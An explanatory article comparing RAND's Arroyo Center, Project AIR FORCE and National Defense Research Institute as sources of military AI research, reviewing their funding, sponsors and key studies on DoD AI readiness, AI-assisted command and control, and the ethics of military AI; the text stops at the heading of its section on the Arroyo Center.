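# Military AI research at RAND: the Arroyo Center, Project AIR FORCE and the National Defense Research Institute compared

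## How to tell which RAND center produced a study, and for whom

RAND is a nonprofit research organization that advises governments on policy. It does most of its work for the US military through three research centers: the Arroyo Center for the Army, Project AIR FORCE (PAF) for the Air Force and Space Force, and the National Defense Research Institute (NDRI) for the Office of the Secretary of Defense, the Joint Staff, the Navy and several others. All three have published studies of artificial intelligence (AI), meaning software for tasks such as recognizing images, drafting text or planning. The studies look alike, and press accounts tend to credit them all simply to "RAND". But each began with a question from a particular office, and advice for an Army command may be of little use to an official who sets policy for the whole Department of Defense (DoD), which official documents of 2026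 call the Department of War.

Each center is a federally funded research and development center (FFRDC), which an outside organization runs to meet a long-term government research need. An FFRDC may not compete for ordinary contracts, so it can see plans, budgets and company data that the government would hesitate to show a firm that might bid for the next contract. *Saving the Government Money*, a January 2025 brochure in which RAND makes the case for itself, argues that some problems need teams from several disciplines for many years, and that the work calls for stronger safeguards against conflicts of interest than commercial contracts usually have. The safeguards it describes concern money and commercial ties, and the sponsor remains free to choose the research question.

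### The three centers

PAF, the oldest of the three centers, began in 1946 as Project RAND, before RAND was a separate organization. It took its present name in the 1970s to distinguish RAND's work for the Air Force from its work for other sponsors. The Department of the Air Force, which includes the Space Force, sponsors PAF.

The Arroyo Center started in 1982 at the Jet Propulsion Laboratory, a NASA laboratory in California, and moved to RAND in 1984. RAND describes it as the Army's sole FFRDC for studies and analysis.

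NDRI also dates from 1984 and has by far the longest list of sponsors. They are the Navy and Marine Corps, the Secretary of Defense's own office, the Joint Staff, the defense agencies, the defense intelligence organizations and the combatant commands, which are the headquarters that direct operations in a region or a field such as special operations. RAND runs a fourth FFRDC, founded in 2016, for the Department of Homeland Security.

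Arroyo is part of the RAND Army Research Division, and NDRI is part of the RAND National Security Research Division. The National Security Research Division also works for other clients, so its name on a title page does not by itself show that NDRI produced the study. PAF is the name of both a division and an FFRDC.

### From a question to a study

The Army's procedure is the easiest to follow because RAND describes the committee that runs it, the Arroyo Center Policy Committee. Its members are senior Army civilians and officers, including the Under Secretary, the Vice Chief of Staff, the assistant secretaries for acquisition and for manpower, the heads of staff directorates such as intelligence and logistics, and representatives of commands ranging from Forces Command to Army Cyber Command. The committee develops Arroyo's core research agenda and vets the additional projects that Army commands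 suggest. At least twice a year it meets Arroyo's managers to give guidance, review the annual research plan and approve individual projects. A study of AI in vehicle maintenance, for example, could therefore begin as part of the plan or as a request from a command that wants help with its own workshops, and the Army's leaders would have a say in whether it goes ahead either way.

More is public about the requests PAF and NDRI receive than about the people who choose among them. RAND's brochure gives several examples. Air Combat Command, which prepares the Air Force's combat units, asked PAF to compare ways of supplying aircraft that play the enemy in fighter training. PAF found that the commercial jets then flying at Nellis Air Force Base were the lowest-value option for the training that the Air Force's Warfare Center required, and the command canceled the contract in 2022, avoiding the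 remaining $110 million in costs. In 2020, US Special Operations Command asked NDRI whether a $3 billion purchase of 75 new surveillance and attack aircraft would be worthwhile, and NDRI's analysis favored the purchase. In another case, NDRI advised against an amphibious transport plane that the same command had already budgeted for, and the command dropped the project.

RAND picked these cases to advertise savings, so they don't indicate how often clients take its advice. They do show that a common starting point is a command that has something to buy or cancel and wants an outside analysis first, and that a center can tell a client to stop.

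The contracts contain little information about individual studies. GovCon Wire's *RAND Receives $417M DOD Policy Research Support Contract* (2021) describes NDRI's previous contract as "indefinite-delivery/indefinite-quantity", meaning that it set the terms and a ceiling, and the government placed orders as needs arose. The contract covered acquisition and technology, forces and resources, cyber and intelligence, international security, and naval forces, which is nearly the whole range of defense policy. PAF also works through orders. HigherGov's *Delivery Order FA701426F0028* (2026) records one from January 2026, worth up to $953,000, under "Need For Fee 2025", a label that suggests a payment to RAND on top of its costs, with no study attached.

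Arroyo and PAF each serve a single military department, and the Army's committee can build an agenda around the Army's problems. NDRI serves offices whose responsibilities range from all of DoD to one service or one command. The center's name is therefore a weaker clue to the likely reader of an NDRI study than of an Arroyo study, and the client's name matters more.

### What the sponsors pay

The Department of War's *RDT&E Programs (R-1)* (2026), the annual table of military research and development spending, has separate lines for the Arroyo Center and Project AIR FORCE.

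| Budget line | Fiscal 2025, actual | Fiscal 2026, enacted | Fiscal 2027, requested |
|---|---|---|---|
| Arroyo Center (0605103A) | $31.1 million | $10.9 million | $10.7 million |
| Project AIR FORCE (0605101F) | $38.3 million | $32.0 million | $13.3 million |

Arroyo's budget line fell by about 65 percent in one year, and the 2027 request would keep it near the new level. PAF's line fell by about a sixth in 2026, and the request would cut it by more than half. If Congress approved the request, both centers would have roughly 35 percent of what they had in 2025. The table doesn't include reasons for the cuts. Unless other Army or Air Force offices make up the difference, less money will be available for studies, including those on AI.

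NDRI's figure comes from a Pentagon contract notice, reproduced in ClearanceJobs' *Contracts Valued at $7.5 Million and Above*. On July 2, 2026, the Pentagon announced a task order for NDRI worth $452,461,776, or $985,625,480 with every option. Washington Headquarters Services, which handles contracts for the Secretary's office, placed the order. The notice gives an estimated completion date of August 1, 2026, thirty days after the announcement, and *RAND NDRI Lands $452M WHS Research & Analysis Task Order* (Jamison, 2026) repeats it. That date is hard to believe, because NDRI's previous contract had a ceiling of $417 million for the whole period from early 2021 to the end of 2025, and this order would provide more than that for one month of studies. The most likely explanation is an error in the year, but the order's real length remains uncertain.

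The budget lines and the task order can't be compared directly, and doing so makes NDRI look dozens of times larger than Arroyo. The budget lines cover one year of money from one research account. The task order is a maximum, probably for several years, and the Pentagon committed no funds when it announced the order. It also covers many sponsors, who may draw on different accounts. The old contract's ceiling, which works out at about $85 million a year, allows a somewhat fairer comparison, but it limits orders and doesn't measure what the sponsors spent. The service budget lines may also leave out work that individual commands pay for.

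### How to check a report

A RAND report usually names the office that sponsored the work, then the research program, then the center, or FFRDC. Older reports give these names in the preface, and newer ones give them in a section about the report itself. The report's web page has a shorter note headed "Research conducted by". Several of NDRI's programs have "Center" in their own names, so they can be mistaken for FFRDCs. The Acquisition and Technology Policy Center, for example, is a program inside NDRI.

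NDRI's 2019 assessment of DoD's readiness for AI is a simple case. According to *The Department of Defense's Posture for Artificial Intelligence*, RAND's short summary of the report, Congress requested the study in the annual defense policy act for 2019. The director of the Joint Artificial Intelligence Center (JAIC), then DoD's coordinating office for AI, also requested it. Both had an interest in the department as a whole, which matches the study's scope.

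*Improving Sense-Making with Artificial Intelligence* (Warren, Menthe and colleagues, 2025) examines the data, technologies, processes and policies that the Department of the Air Force will need over the next decade for sense-making, the work of turning scattered reports into an understanding of a situation. The abstract ties the study to that department, so PAF probably produced it. To learn whether the question came from intelligence officers, planners or buyers within the department, a reader needs the fuller statement in the report.

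The Army example shows how a study's subject can be mistaken for its client. *Army Analytic Capabilities* (2021), by William Marcellino and colleagues, developed tools for searching the text of Army contracts that computers could not previously read. RAND's brochure credits the study to an Arroyo team. Its subtitle describes it as a case study within Army Contracting Command, but that does not establish whether the command also commissioned it.

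Subject matter is also a poor guide to which center produced a study. RAND's list of PAF publications includes a study of career tracks for Army and Navy officers, and its list for the National Security Research Division includes one on soldiers at risk of suicide. *An Experiment in Tactical Wargaming with Platforms Enabled by Artificial Intelligence* (Tarraf, Gilmore, et al., 2020) adapted a commercial tabletop wargame to see how remotely operated and autonomous combat vehicles would perform in company-sized battles. Its focus on ground combat suggests the Army, but that isn't enough to show that Arroyo produced it.

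The preface is also the place to look for dates, which can differ considerably from the one on the cover. According to the preface of RAND's report on the ethics of military AI (RAND, 2020), the research ran from October 2017 to September 2018. The sponsor received the report in October 2018, but it was not approved for public release until March 2020, seventeen months later. The preface includes a warning that the report does not describe the state of affairs at publication, because new organizations had appeared in the meantime.

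### RAND studies from outside the three centers

Some RAND reports on AI and war have no US military client. RAND's publication page for one author, *Dwight Phillips*, lists the organization's research divisions, seven in the United States and two abroad. Black, Eken and colleagues (2024) wrote *Strategic competition in the age of AI*, about the risks and opportunities of military AI, for RAND Europe, one of the two divisions abroad.

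Another source of such work is RAND Global and Emerging Risks, a US division that RAND describes as dealing with large threats to civilization and global security, including the rapid advance of AI. One of its units studies artificial general intelligence (AGI), usually understood as AI that matches people across most kinds of mental work. RAND's *Center for the Geopolitics of AGI* states that the unit starts its own research and pays for it from RAND's operating income and philanthropic gifts, and that donors have no influence on the findings. Because no military office has requested such a study, researchers can take up a broader question, but no official has committed to using the result.

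A report of January 2026 shows why the check has to go back to the report itself. Burdette (2026), in *How Artificial Intelligence Could Reshape Four Essential Competitions in Future Warfare*, writing with six colleagues, offers a framework and a preliminary assessment of how AI may change war. The framework divides the subject into four contests:

- quantity against quality;
- hiding against finding;
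- centralized against decentralized command and control (C2), the planning and direction of forces by a commander and staff;
- cyber offense against cyber defense.

The authors suggest that US forces look for ways to use AI to support mass, deception, cyber resilience and mission command, in which a commander sets the aim and leaves subordinates to decide how to reach it. Each recommendation corresponds to one of the four contests, and no single service could act on all four recommendations alone. Together, they imply that the US military may have to change how it traditionally operates.

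It is harder to establish who paid for the study. The notice from the Security Studies Program at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology, where Burdette studied, credits only RAND. A catalog entry for the report, under Heitzenrater, Frelinger and colleagues (2026), lists all seven authors and gives the report number, RRA4316-1, but reports from Arroyo, PAF and NDRI all use numbers in that form. Given its broad subject, the report probably belongs to Global and Emerging Risks. Until the report's funding statement confirms who produced and paid for it, it is safer to cite the study as RAND's and name no client.

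The authors' names don't reveal the center either, because RAND's analysts move between centers. Edward Geist and Jasmin Léveillé both worked on NDRI's 2019 assessment and on PAF's 2021 study of machine learning in command. Geist also wrote the 2026 report with six others, including David Frelinger, who took part in the combat-vehicle wargame. Two shared analysts don't make the NDRI and PAF teams the same, but the overlap makes it less likely that differences between the centers' findings come from each having its own school of analysts, and more likely that they come from clients asking for different things.

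## NDRI's 2019 assessment of whether the Pentagon was ready for AI

The question behind NDRI's 2019 assessment came partly from Section 238(e) of the annual defense policy act for fiscal 2019 and partly from conversations about what that provision meant. It required DoD's senior official for coordinating AI to complete a study of the technology within a year and report to Congress. The law did not specify who should write the report, as the news site Breaking Defense pointed out in December 2019. In December 2018, Lieutenant General Jack Shanahan, the JAIC's director, asked NDRI for an independent assessment "in the spirit of" the provision. Shanahan did not formally become the senior official until October 2019, after the team had finished its government interviews.

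The law called for a national-level review of advances in AI and of the department's "competitiveness", but the congressional staff who had drafted the provision wanted to know whether DoD was in a position to build and buy AI. They said so at a meeting in January 2019, according to *The Department of Defense Posture for Artificial Intelligence* (Tarraf, Shelton and colleagues, 2019). They already had plenty of reports on the technology and its possible uses, though they thought some "myth busting" would help. The JAIC also wanted the review to focus on the department itself, and it left ethics out because the Defense Innovation Board, an outside advisory panel, was already drafting principles. The assessment therefore doesn't show whether the US military was ahead of or behind rivals such as China or Russia, and it doesn't address which uses of AI would be right.

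The team also assumed that DoD should adopt AI throughout the department and did not test whether a few well-chosen uses would serve better. On this point, Breaking Defense cautioned that RAND, though respected for its independence, was not known for challenging the premises of DoD's questions.

### How the team gathered its evidence

The work took about nine months and began with interviews, 68 of them in government, including 59 in DoD. Most of the DoD interviewees worked in the Secretary's office or in the four services, including their research laboratories. Only one combatant command, Transportation Command, took part. Another 34 interviews, 25 in industry and nine at universities, covered how other organizations developed and adopted AI. The companies included Amazon, Microsoft, Boeing and Lockheed Martin. The team added investment banks because they used AI for many purposes, as DoD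 did, and hospitals because they, like DoD, depended on a mix of computer systems from different contractors.

The team reviewed DoD's AI investments using program-level data from the 2019 and 2020 budget requests. The results are in a non-public annex, so outside readers cannot check whether the spending supports the published findings. The team also drew lessons about how the military adopts new technology from six historical case studies, on subjects such as drones, cyber forces and DoD's earlier experience with AI. It consulted published literature as questions arose and did not attempt a systematic review.

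Researchers took notes at the interviews rather than recording them, so that people would speak freely. One researcher sorted the notes in detail for each topic, which kept the sorting consistent but left no second person's sorting to compare it with. The published account usually attributes a view to "some" interviewees, which makes it hard to judge how common the view was.

The conclusions depend on the team's judgment as well as on the interviews. For example, many interviewees treated testing AI as ordinary software testing, a view the team rejected on technical grounds. The team did not interview the intelligence agencies, the national laboratories or other FFRDCs, and it acknowledged that its choice of companies depended partly on which ones would agree to talk.

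### The verdict on six dimensions

Tarraf and colleagues divided DoD's readiness, which they called its "posture", into organization, advancement, adoption, innovation, data and talent. They concluded that DoD was "significantly challenged" on all six.

*Organization* covers strategy, money, structure and the division of authority. DoD had an ambitious AI strategy but no baselines or targets for judging progress. The services had their own AI offices, usually with unclear powers, and a captain co-led the Air Force's team. The Army and the Air Force, two of RAND's main clients, also had different plans. The Army's emphasized AI for combat, while the Air Force's concentrated on data, infrastructure and skills.

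*Advancement* means research, prototypes and testing, and *adoption* means buying, fielding and maintaining the technology and changing doctrine to suit it. The team reported on the two together because development continues after fielding, when an AI system may need retraining every few days. In 16 interviews, technical staff described a lack of reliable methods for testing AI. Researchers in different parts of DoD learned of each other's work mainly through personal contacts, and developers had few regular ways to hear from users.

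*Innovation* covers the internal culture and ways to bring in outside ideas. Interviewees complained of short research projects, inflexible funding, and contracting procedures that deterred startups. Most of these problems would have affected any new technology.

The evidence on *data*, a category that includes the rules and equipment for using it, was more specific. Some interviewees reported waiting most of a year for access to data and then needing up to six months to understand it. The team gave the example of an Army database that gives the number of tanks at a base. Without documentation, a user cannot tell whether the number means working tanks, tanks assigned to one unit or every tank on the site.

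*Talent* covers the people DoD needs and how it recruits and keeps them. DoD had no job category for AI specialists, who worked under titles such as engineer, program analyst or operations researcher. As a result, it could not count them reliably or plan their careers.

The evidence shows real obstacles in every area, but "significantly challenged" doesn't specify how serious they were. The team criticized DoD for lacking baselines but gave no scores of its own, so a later study cannot measure how far DoD has progressed since 2019.

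### How soon the team expected AI to arrive

The team sorted military AI into three overlapping categories based on four conditions: how much control DoD has over the setting, how much data and computing power are available, how fast the system must respond, and how serious a failure would be. RAND's 2021 summary of the assessment gives a timeline in years for each category, counted from 2019 and assuming sustained investment.

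| Category | Usual conditions | Example | Expected use at scale |
|---|---|---|---|
| Enterprise AI | Controlled setting, ample data, time to correct mistakes | Managing service members' health records | Within 5 years |
| Mission-support AI | Between office and combat conditions | Project Maven, which helps analysts search drone video | 5 to 10 years for most uses |
| Operational AI | Hostile setting, fast pace, scarce computing power, grave consequences of failure | Skyborg, an Air Force prototype for AI-piloted drones | More than 10 years for most uses |

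The waits were longer partly because companies had designed their AI for commercial purposes. If a set of satellite images contains ten missile launchers and a program flags four objects, all of them launchers, its *precision* (the share of flagged objects that are correct) is 100 percent, but its *recall* (the share of launchers it finds) is only 40 percent. Commercial search tools favor precision, but an analyst looking for launchers needs high recall and can discard a few false alarms. Deep learning, the method behind most recent advances, was also easy to fool and often failed when moved to a new task.

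The order of the three categories has better support than the dates. In 15 interviews, people with technical backgrounds put enterprise AI closest to use and operational AI furthest away, and no interviewee expected operational AI to come first. The five-year steps came from companies' planning periods. The team called the result a rule of thumb and acknowledged that individual combat uses could arrive much sooner.

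### From evidence to a recommendation

The first recommendation was to match authority and resources to the job of spreading AI through DoD. DoD had made the JAIC the focal point of its AI strategy and told other offices to coordinate with it on any new AI project costing more than $15 million a year. But interviews showed that the JAIC could not redirect money or stop a project. It could keep a list of what the services were doing but had little means of changing what they did.

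The team next looked at how companies had managed similar changes. Industry interviewees favored a central effort with long-term funding and support from the top, and one of them considered early centralization a key to success. The team concluded that DoD needed something similar and offered two ways to get it:

- Give the JAIC authority over the services' AI budgets and staff, which would probably require action by Congress.
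- Strengthen a central AI office in each service and bring their leaders together in a council under the JAIC's director, which DoD could do under existing law.

With either option, the JAIC's director would appear at least once a year before the Deputy Secretary's main management forum.

The argument is weakest where it applies evidence from companies to DoD. A chief executive can usually overrule a division, whereas Congress had recently returned power over acquisition to the services. The team acknowledged this and compared DoD to a conglomerate, which is why it offered the second option. The first option would also have given more power to the office that commissioned the study. That doesn't prove bias, and the team criticized the JAIC for having no five-year plan, but the client's interest is relevant when judging that option.

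DoD replied politely but committed to little. Its chief information officer, Dana Deasy, Shanahan's superior, called the report a "thorough and thoughtful critique" and promised to consider it alongside the work of two advisory bodies. A JAIC spokesman told the news site MeriTalk that DoD had "not been standing still" and had reached some of the same conclusions. By then Shanahan had become the senior official for AI, but Breaking Defense reported that the new role allowed the JAIC only to guide the services.

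### What has changed since 2019

DoD closed the JAIC in 2022 and replaced it with the Chief Digital and Artificial Intelligence Officer (CDAO), who reported directly to the Deputy Secretary. That gave the new office the access to senior leaders that NDRI had wanted for the JAIC. In August 2025, DoD moved the CDAO down a level, under the Under Secretary for Research and Engineering. *Artificial Intelligence*, an October 2026 report from the Government Accountability Office, which audits federal programs for Congress, describes both changes.

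The Congressional Research Service's *Realignment of DOD's Chief Digital and AI Officer (CDAO)* mentions analysts who feared that the move would create new bureaucratic barriers. In Federal News Network's *AI & Data Exchange 2026* (2026), Andrew Mapes, a senior CDAO official, credited the move with letting the office concentrate on delivering AI, though he had an obvious interest in defending it. The CDAO sets policy for responsible AI, DoD's program for making AI systems safe and trustworthy, and the services and agencies carry it out. This arrangement is closer to NDRI's second option than to its first.

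DoD has made some progress on strategy. It replaced its 2018 AI strategy in 2023, and GAO accepted its new process for reviewing the strategy annually. The January 2026 strategy sets deadlines for AI development and requires the department to measure how new AI affects its missions, which partly answers NDRI's complaint about missing metrics. It mainly emphasizes speed, and calls for an "AI first" force on a wartime footing and for models whose terms of use do not restrict lawful military applications. NDRI, by contrast, had urged realistic expectations and a testing budget for every AI project.

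Poor coordination has lasted longer. GAO described a similar problem in its 2026 review, which deals with responsible AI and is narrower than the 2019 assessment. According to Bot Mutiny's *Pentagon Responsible AI* (2026), a blog post about the review, the council that coordinates this work did not meet from late 2024 until August 2025. Officials from four parts of DoD told GAO that during the gap they had run into problems that collaboration would have helped solve. GAO recommended that the CDAO define the council's roles and meeting schedule and address its staffing needs, and DoD agreed.

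The staff shortage also continues. Oliverio (2026) reported in *Pentagon AI oversight office struggles to keep pace with department's ambitions* that the CDAO had filled three of its ten authorized positions for responsible AI as of February 2026. Ten positions are a tiny part of the workforce, so a separate GAO recommendation is better evidence. GAO had asked DoD for a timeline for fully defining and identifying its AI workforce. DoD planned to assign codes to the jobs by September 2026 but said it needed more money, and as of September 2025 it had given GAO no further update.

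Testing also remains a concern. GAO asked ten parts of DoD about one AI project each. EconoTimes' *GAO Finds Uneven Oversight Across 10 Pentagon AI Use Cases* (2026) reports that four respondents had no project requirements matching DoD's principles for responsible AI, and three did not know whether anyone would continuously monitor the system's output. Ten projects cannot represent the whole department, but the answers are troubling because some companies had suggested monitoring to NDRI as a practical substitute for full testing. The 2019 team doubted that monitoring would be enough in combat, where operators may notice a fault too late or be unable to switch the system off.

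RAND's *Acquiring Generative Artificial Intelligence for U.S. Department of Defense Influence Activities* (2025) found similar gaps in one field, the use of AI to produce and analyze material meant to influence foreign audiences. Researchers interviewed experts and held a workshop, and found no department-wide plan for this use and poor communication between the people who buy the tools and the people who use them. They recommended that DoD or the CDAO buy widely useful tools such as ChatGPT, and that individual units buy specialized ones. The study may be NDRI's, since its subject fits that center's sponsors.

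The five years forecast for enterprise AI in 2019 ended in 2024. The CDAO has since opened GenAI.mil, a site where all military, civilian and contract staff can use generative AI. This wide access came somewhat later than forecast, and through a kind of AI that the team had not listed among the leading advances of 2019. Mission-support AI appears to be on schedule, since US forces used Maven in targeting during the 2026 war with Iran. But the categories overlap, because a mistake by a support tool used in this way can now have the consequences that the team associated with operational AI.

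It is too early to say whether the forecast for operational AI was right. It would be wrong if most kinds of operational AI came into use across the forces before late 2029. DoD reported 378 AI uses in February 2026, and the projects GAO examined included automatic target recognition, but the total does not show how many uses are combat systems or how many units rely on them.

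## Project AIR FORCE on where AI fits in command, and on its ethics

In 2019, while NDRI was examining DoD as a whole, the Air Force Research Laboratory's Information Directorate asked PAF where AI could help the Air Force with C2. The resulting study, *Exploring the Feasibility and Utility of Machine Learning-Assisted Command and Control* (Walsh, Menthe and colleagues, 2021), sets out a procedure for judging whether a particular AI system fits a particular command problem. That procedure suits a laboratory, which has to decide which technologies to develop.

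Part of the Air Force's difficulty was speed. Its air operations centers, the headquarters that plan and direct air campaigns, work on a 72-hour cycle, but conditions in war usually change faster than that. In the 1991 Gulf War, 20 to 40 percent of sorties changed between planning and execution. Staff managed to replan by hand then and in later wars, but the team doubted that they could do so against an opponent of similar strength, with aircraft in short supply.

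### From a command problem to a score

The procedure starts with the problem. An analyst interviews someone who has done the job and asks for a rating from 0 to 4 on each of ten characteristics. A higher number means a harder problem. The characteristics fall into four groups:

- *Time*: how fast staff must plan, and how quickly conditions change.
- *Complexity*: how many situations and options there are, and how hard it is to split the problem into parts.
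- *Information*: how scarce the data are, how much noise they contain, how unpredictable the results of an action are, how unclear the goals are, and how much is unknown.
- *Importance*: what the commander stands to gain or lose.

The team rated ten games and test environments that AI researchers commonly use, and officers rated ten military processes. For the games, 30 percent of the ratings were above zero, compared with 93 percent for the military processes. Chess players, for example, see the whole board and play by fixed rules, while an officer managing a surveillance plane's radar faces bad weather, jamming and an enemy who is trying to hide. The team concluded that success at games was weak evidence that an AI system would be useful in command.

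The analyst next rates the AI system, again from 0 to 4, on eight capabilities. They include *soundness* (it gives only valid answers), *optimality* (its answers are close to the best possible), *robustness* (it copes with surprises) and *assuredness* (an expert can confirm that it works as intended). To connect the two lists, Walsh and colleagues asked a panel of 49 AI experts, 25 of whom stayed for the final round, how important each capability was for each characteristic. The panel judged 36 of the 80 possible pairs critical. Robustness was critical for nine of the ten characteristics, more than any other capability.

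The analyst calculates the suitability score by multiplying the problem's rating by the system's rating for each of those 36 pairs, then adding up the results.

### Planning a day of air attacks

The team applied the method to the master air attack plan, which assigns aircraft and refueling tankers to the next day's missions. Two shifts of planners spend 24 hours producing one, mostly by hand. An officer with experience of the job rated it 3 on both scarce data and high stakes, and lower on everything else.

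The team compared two programs. A *solver* represents the plan as a set of equations and searches for the combination of missions with the highest total value. A *priority rule* schedules the most important mission first, then the next, until it runs out of aircraft or time. Neither program learns from data, despite the study's title.

In the table below, a capability's weight is the sum of the ratings for the problem characteristics that make it critical. For example, computational efficiency, or how well a program handles larger problems, is critical for planning speed, changing conditions and complexity. The officer rated each of these at 2, so computational efficiency has a weight of 6.

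| Capability | Weight | Solver: rating and points | Priority rule: rating and points |
|---|---|---|---|
| Computational efficiency | 6 | 0 → 0 | 4 → 24 |
| Data efficiency | 9 | 4 → 36 | 4 → 36 |
| Soundness | 5 | 4 → 20 | 4 → 20 |
| Optimality | 3 | 4 → 12 | 1 → 3 |
| Robustness | 16 | 2 → 32 | 2 → 32 |
| Explainability | 8 | 3 → 24 | 4 → 32 |
| Assuredness | 13 | 4 → 52 | 4 → 52 |
| **Total** | | **176** | **199** |

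The eighth capability, learning, adds nothing to either total. The priority rule scores higher because it is fast and easy to explain, and because the panel considered an optimal solution critical only when the stakes are high.

The team then ran both programs on a test problem with 50 possible missions, 20 aircraft, four tankers and eight bases. The priority rule took two seconds to produce a plan within 17 percent of the best possible value. The solver overtook it after about ten minutes and came within 2 percent after ten hours. The two plans contained almost the same number of missions, 31 and 32, but the solver used tankers far better, refueling an average of 7.5 missions per tanker flight, compared with 2.6 under the priority rule.

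The priority rule scored higher than the solver, but it is the better choice only when planners must replan within minutes. Planners who have half an hour or a whole day would want the solver's plan. Walsh and colleagues suggested combining the two, so that the solver starts from the rule's quick plan and improves it as time allows. They scored the combination at 200, one point above the rule alone, but did not report testing it. The one-point lead means little because a single officer supplied the problem ratings. A stronger reason to combine them is that planners would get a usable plan at once and a better one later.

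The test was also simpler than a real campaign. Every aircraft was available all day, refueling took no time, and the main test left out the risk from enemy defenses.

### The other two cases

For sensor management, the team used a modified version of the video game *StarCraft II*. A learning program flew an aircraft that had to identify two moving ground units as friend or foe. With a perfect sensor, it came close to the maximum score after about 50 hours of in-game training. When the team made the sensor less reliable at a distance, the program did not learn to watch both units even after 200 hours. The team then added a second program that accounted for the sensor's weaknesses and recommended where to fly, and the first program learned, though more slowly than with a perfect sensor. This is the study's best experimental evidence for combining methods, although it comes from a game with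 two targets and no obstacles.

The personnel recovery case concerned an aircrew missing over unfriendly territory. Such rescues are rare and provide little training data, so human experts estimate how strongly each condition, such as control of the air, would help or hinder each action. A program then calculates the best strategies for both sides. The team scored this partnership at 192 and a human planner alone at 138. More than half of the difference came from a higher rating for assuredness. The team did not test planners with and without the program, so the gap reflects the raters' expectations rather than a measured improvement in rescue plans.

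The last steps of the procedure are to choose measures and test the system. Walsh and colleagues wanted measures of whether the AI behaves as intended, whether it improves the military result, and whether the force can support and deploy it. In their review of 30 research programs at the Defense Advanced Research Projects Agency, DoD's agency for high-risk research, soundness and optimality made up 62 percent of the performance measures. But robustness, which the expert panel ranked first, made up 10 percent.

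### What has aged since 2021

PAF published the study in July 2021 but had shared the work with the Air Force in March 2020. None of the ten AI systems in its sample was a large language model, the kind of AI behind ChatGPT. Each learning system in the sample had to be trained on the task it performed, and most scored 0 or 1 for data efficiency. A general-purpose model can now take on many new tasks from written instructions, and it can write and run a planning program itself. The study's statement that few AI systems had moved into military use is also out of date, since DoD now reports hundreds of uses.

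The low ratings for explainability and assuredness need more careful interpretation. A language model can give reasons for a plan, but they may not match the process that produced it, and a fluent explanation can make a bad plan more persuasive. The advice to combine methods is still sound. A language model can take a commander's instructions and pass them to a solver, and staff can check the solver's output against limits on fuel, aircraft and time.

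The matching method is still useful as a checklist because it makes a buyer describe the job before looking at products, and ask about robustness as well as accuracy. The total score is less useful because it gives all 36 pairs equal weight, and a good result on one capability can hide a disastrous result on another. A fast program that assigns aircraft without enough fuel is useless, whatever its total score. Walsh and colleagues acknowledged that the ratings rest on judgment, that other weights were possible and that a problem's characteristics can change with the situation.

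For chess, the method gave 85 points to an older search technique and 33 to AlphaZero, a learning system that plays better. The team argued that real users also need to understand and verify a system. That is reasonable for an air campaign, but it means the score is not a forecast of which system will do the job best.

*Joint All-Domain Command and Control for Modern Warfare*, PAF's 2020 study for Air Combat Command by Sherrill Lingel and colleagues, examined what AI would require if commanders were to plan across air, land, sea, space and cyber together. It therefore covered shared data and computing infrastructure as well as algorithms. The study helps with planning the modernization of a headquarters, a broader problem than the choice between two programs that the laboratory's study addresses.

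### Keeping analysts able to check the machine

The 2025 study of sense-making, which RAND lists among PAF's publications, dealt with intelligence rather than planning. Warren and colleagues examined how analysts combine different kinds of intelligence to find, locate and track targets. They saw a continuing role for expert systems, an older form of AI that follows rules written by specialists, and advised the department to begin with the tools that disrupt existing work least. They also warned of "tool fatigue" among analysts and urged units to choose tools that fit the way people already work and so need less training.

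Warren and colleagues' warning about skill loss is the most important for command. If software does the routine sorting, analysts may lose the ability to recognize useful evidence themselves, and would then be less able to notice when the software is wrong. Warren and colleagues recommended that the Department of the Air Force's own chief data and AI officer, not DoD's CDAO, prepare a plan to limit this loss, which could include practice datasets for analysts. The recommendation would be stronger with tests of analysts before and after they adopt a tool.

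A RAND report of August 2026 applied a similar concern to training across the force. According to Air Force Times' *Air Force should regard AI as readiness issue across critical career fields* (2026), the report argued that fluency with technology may have to count as a core part of readiness for war, not just as a specialty. It proposed short certificates in AI, data and cyber operations that officers and warrant officers could build up over a career. It found little evidence on how such certificates work in military organizations, so it recommended pilot programs first. The subject fits PAF, but Air Force Times credits only RAND, so it is unconfirmed which RAND center produced the report.

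### The ethics study and the argument over a ban

PAF's 2020 ethics report, by Forrest Morgan and colleagues, was written for a different client, the Air Force's staff for intelligence, surveillance and reconnaissance. The team reviewed published research, interviewed experts and surveyed the American public. They sorted the risks of military AI into three kinds. Ethical risks included unlawful killing, unclear responsibility and harm to human dignity. Operational risks included unreliable systems, hacking and accidents. Strategic risks included a lower threshold for war, faster escalation and the spread of the technology to malicious groups.

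The team also compared the United States with China and Russia and found that both rivals were pursuing military AI. China had said in 2018 that it favored a ban on using fully autonomous weapons, though not on developing them, while Russia and the United States opposed a new ban. Morgan and colleagues concluded that a ban was unlikely to succeed and that the Air Force should prepare to prevail in a world where AI was common in military systems. They also recommended that humans keep control, with commanders responsible for the results, and that the United States explore ways to build confidence and reduce risk with China and Russia.

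Supporters of a ban on autonomous weapons argue that the law of war requires judgments no machine can reliably make, such as whether a wounded soldier is still fighting or whether the likely harm to civilians is excessive. Many add that a machine should never decide to kill a person, however accurate it becomes. Opponents reply that better sensors and faster defenses could save civilians and soldiers, and that inspectors would struggle to verify a ban because a software update can make a remotely operated weapon autonomous.

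Verification is also a problem for the PAF proposal, since an outside inspector can't easily confirm that a human was in control. Supporters of a ban can also point to the 1997 treaty on antipersonnel mines, which changed the behavior of many states even though the United States, China and Russia never joined. The PAF team had good reason to predict that the major powers would refuse a ban, but this doesn't show that a ban would be wrong or that a treaty without those powers would achieve nothing.

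The client's influence is clearest in the recommendations. An Air Force staff can train people, buy equipment and advise diplomats, but it can't sign a treaty. The team also recommended public outreach, partly to avoid a backlash that might limit what the military could do. The report's coverage of risks and other states' positions is useful to a reader deciding whether the United States should support a ban, but it was written for an organization that expected to use the technology.

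### Human control in the 2026 Iran war

US forces used Maven for targeting in the war with Iran, which tested the idea of human control in a way that the debate over autonomous weapons tends to miss. Maven helps people find and select targets, so a ban limited to weapons that attack without human approval would not cover this use. How far AI contributed to mistaken strikes is disputed.

A requirement for human approval can be met with very little human control. An officer who has hours to examine the evidence, and the skill to question it, controls the decision, but one who must approve a long list in minutes may only be confirming the software's choices. The skill loss that Warren and colleagues warned about would make the second situation more likely, even if an officer still approved every strike.

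Morgan and colleagues had a broader standard in mind, that humans be involved throughout a system's life, from development to use. By that standard, the dispute over whether software or people caused a particular error matters less. If a target list relied on old intelligence, someone should have been responsible for updating the list, and someone else for testing whether the system would flag the intelligence as old. To judge whether humans were in control, an investigator would need to know what the approving officer saw, how long the officer had to decide, and how often officers rejected the system's suggestions.

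## The Arroyo Center on bringing automation and AI into Army units

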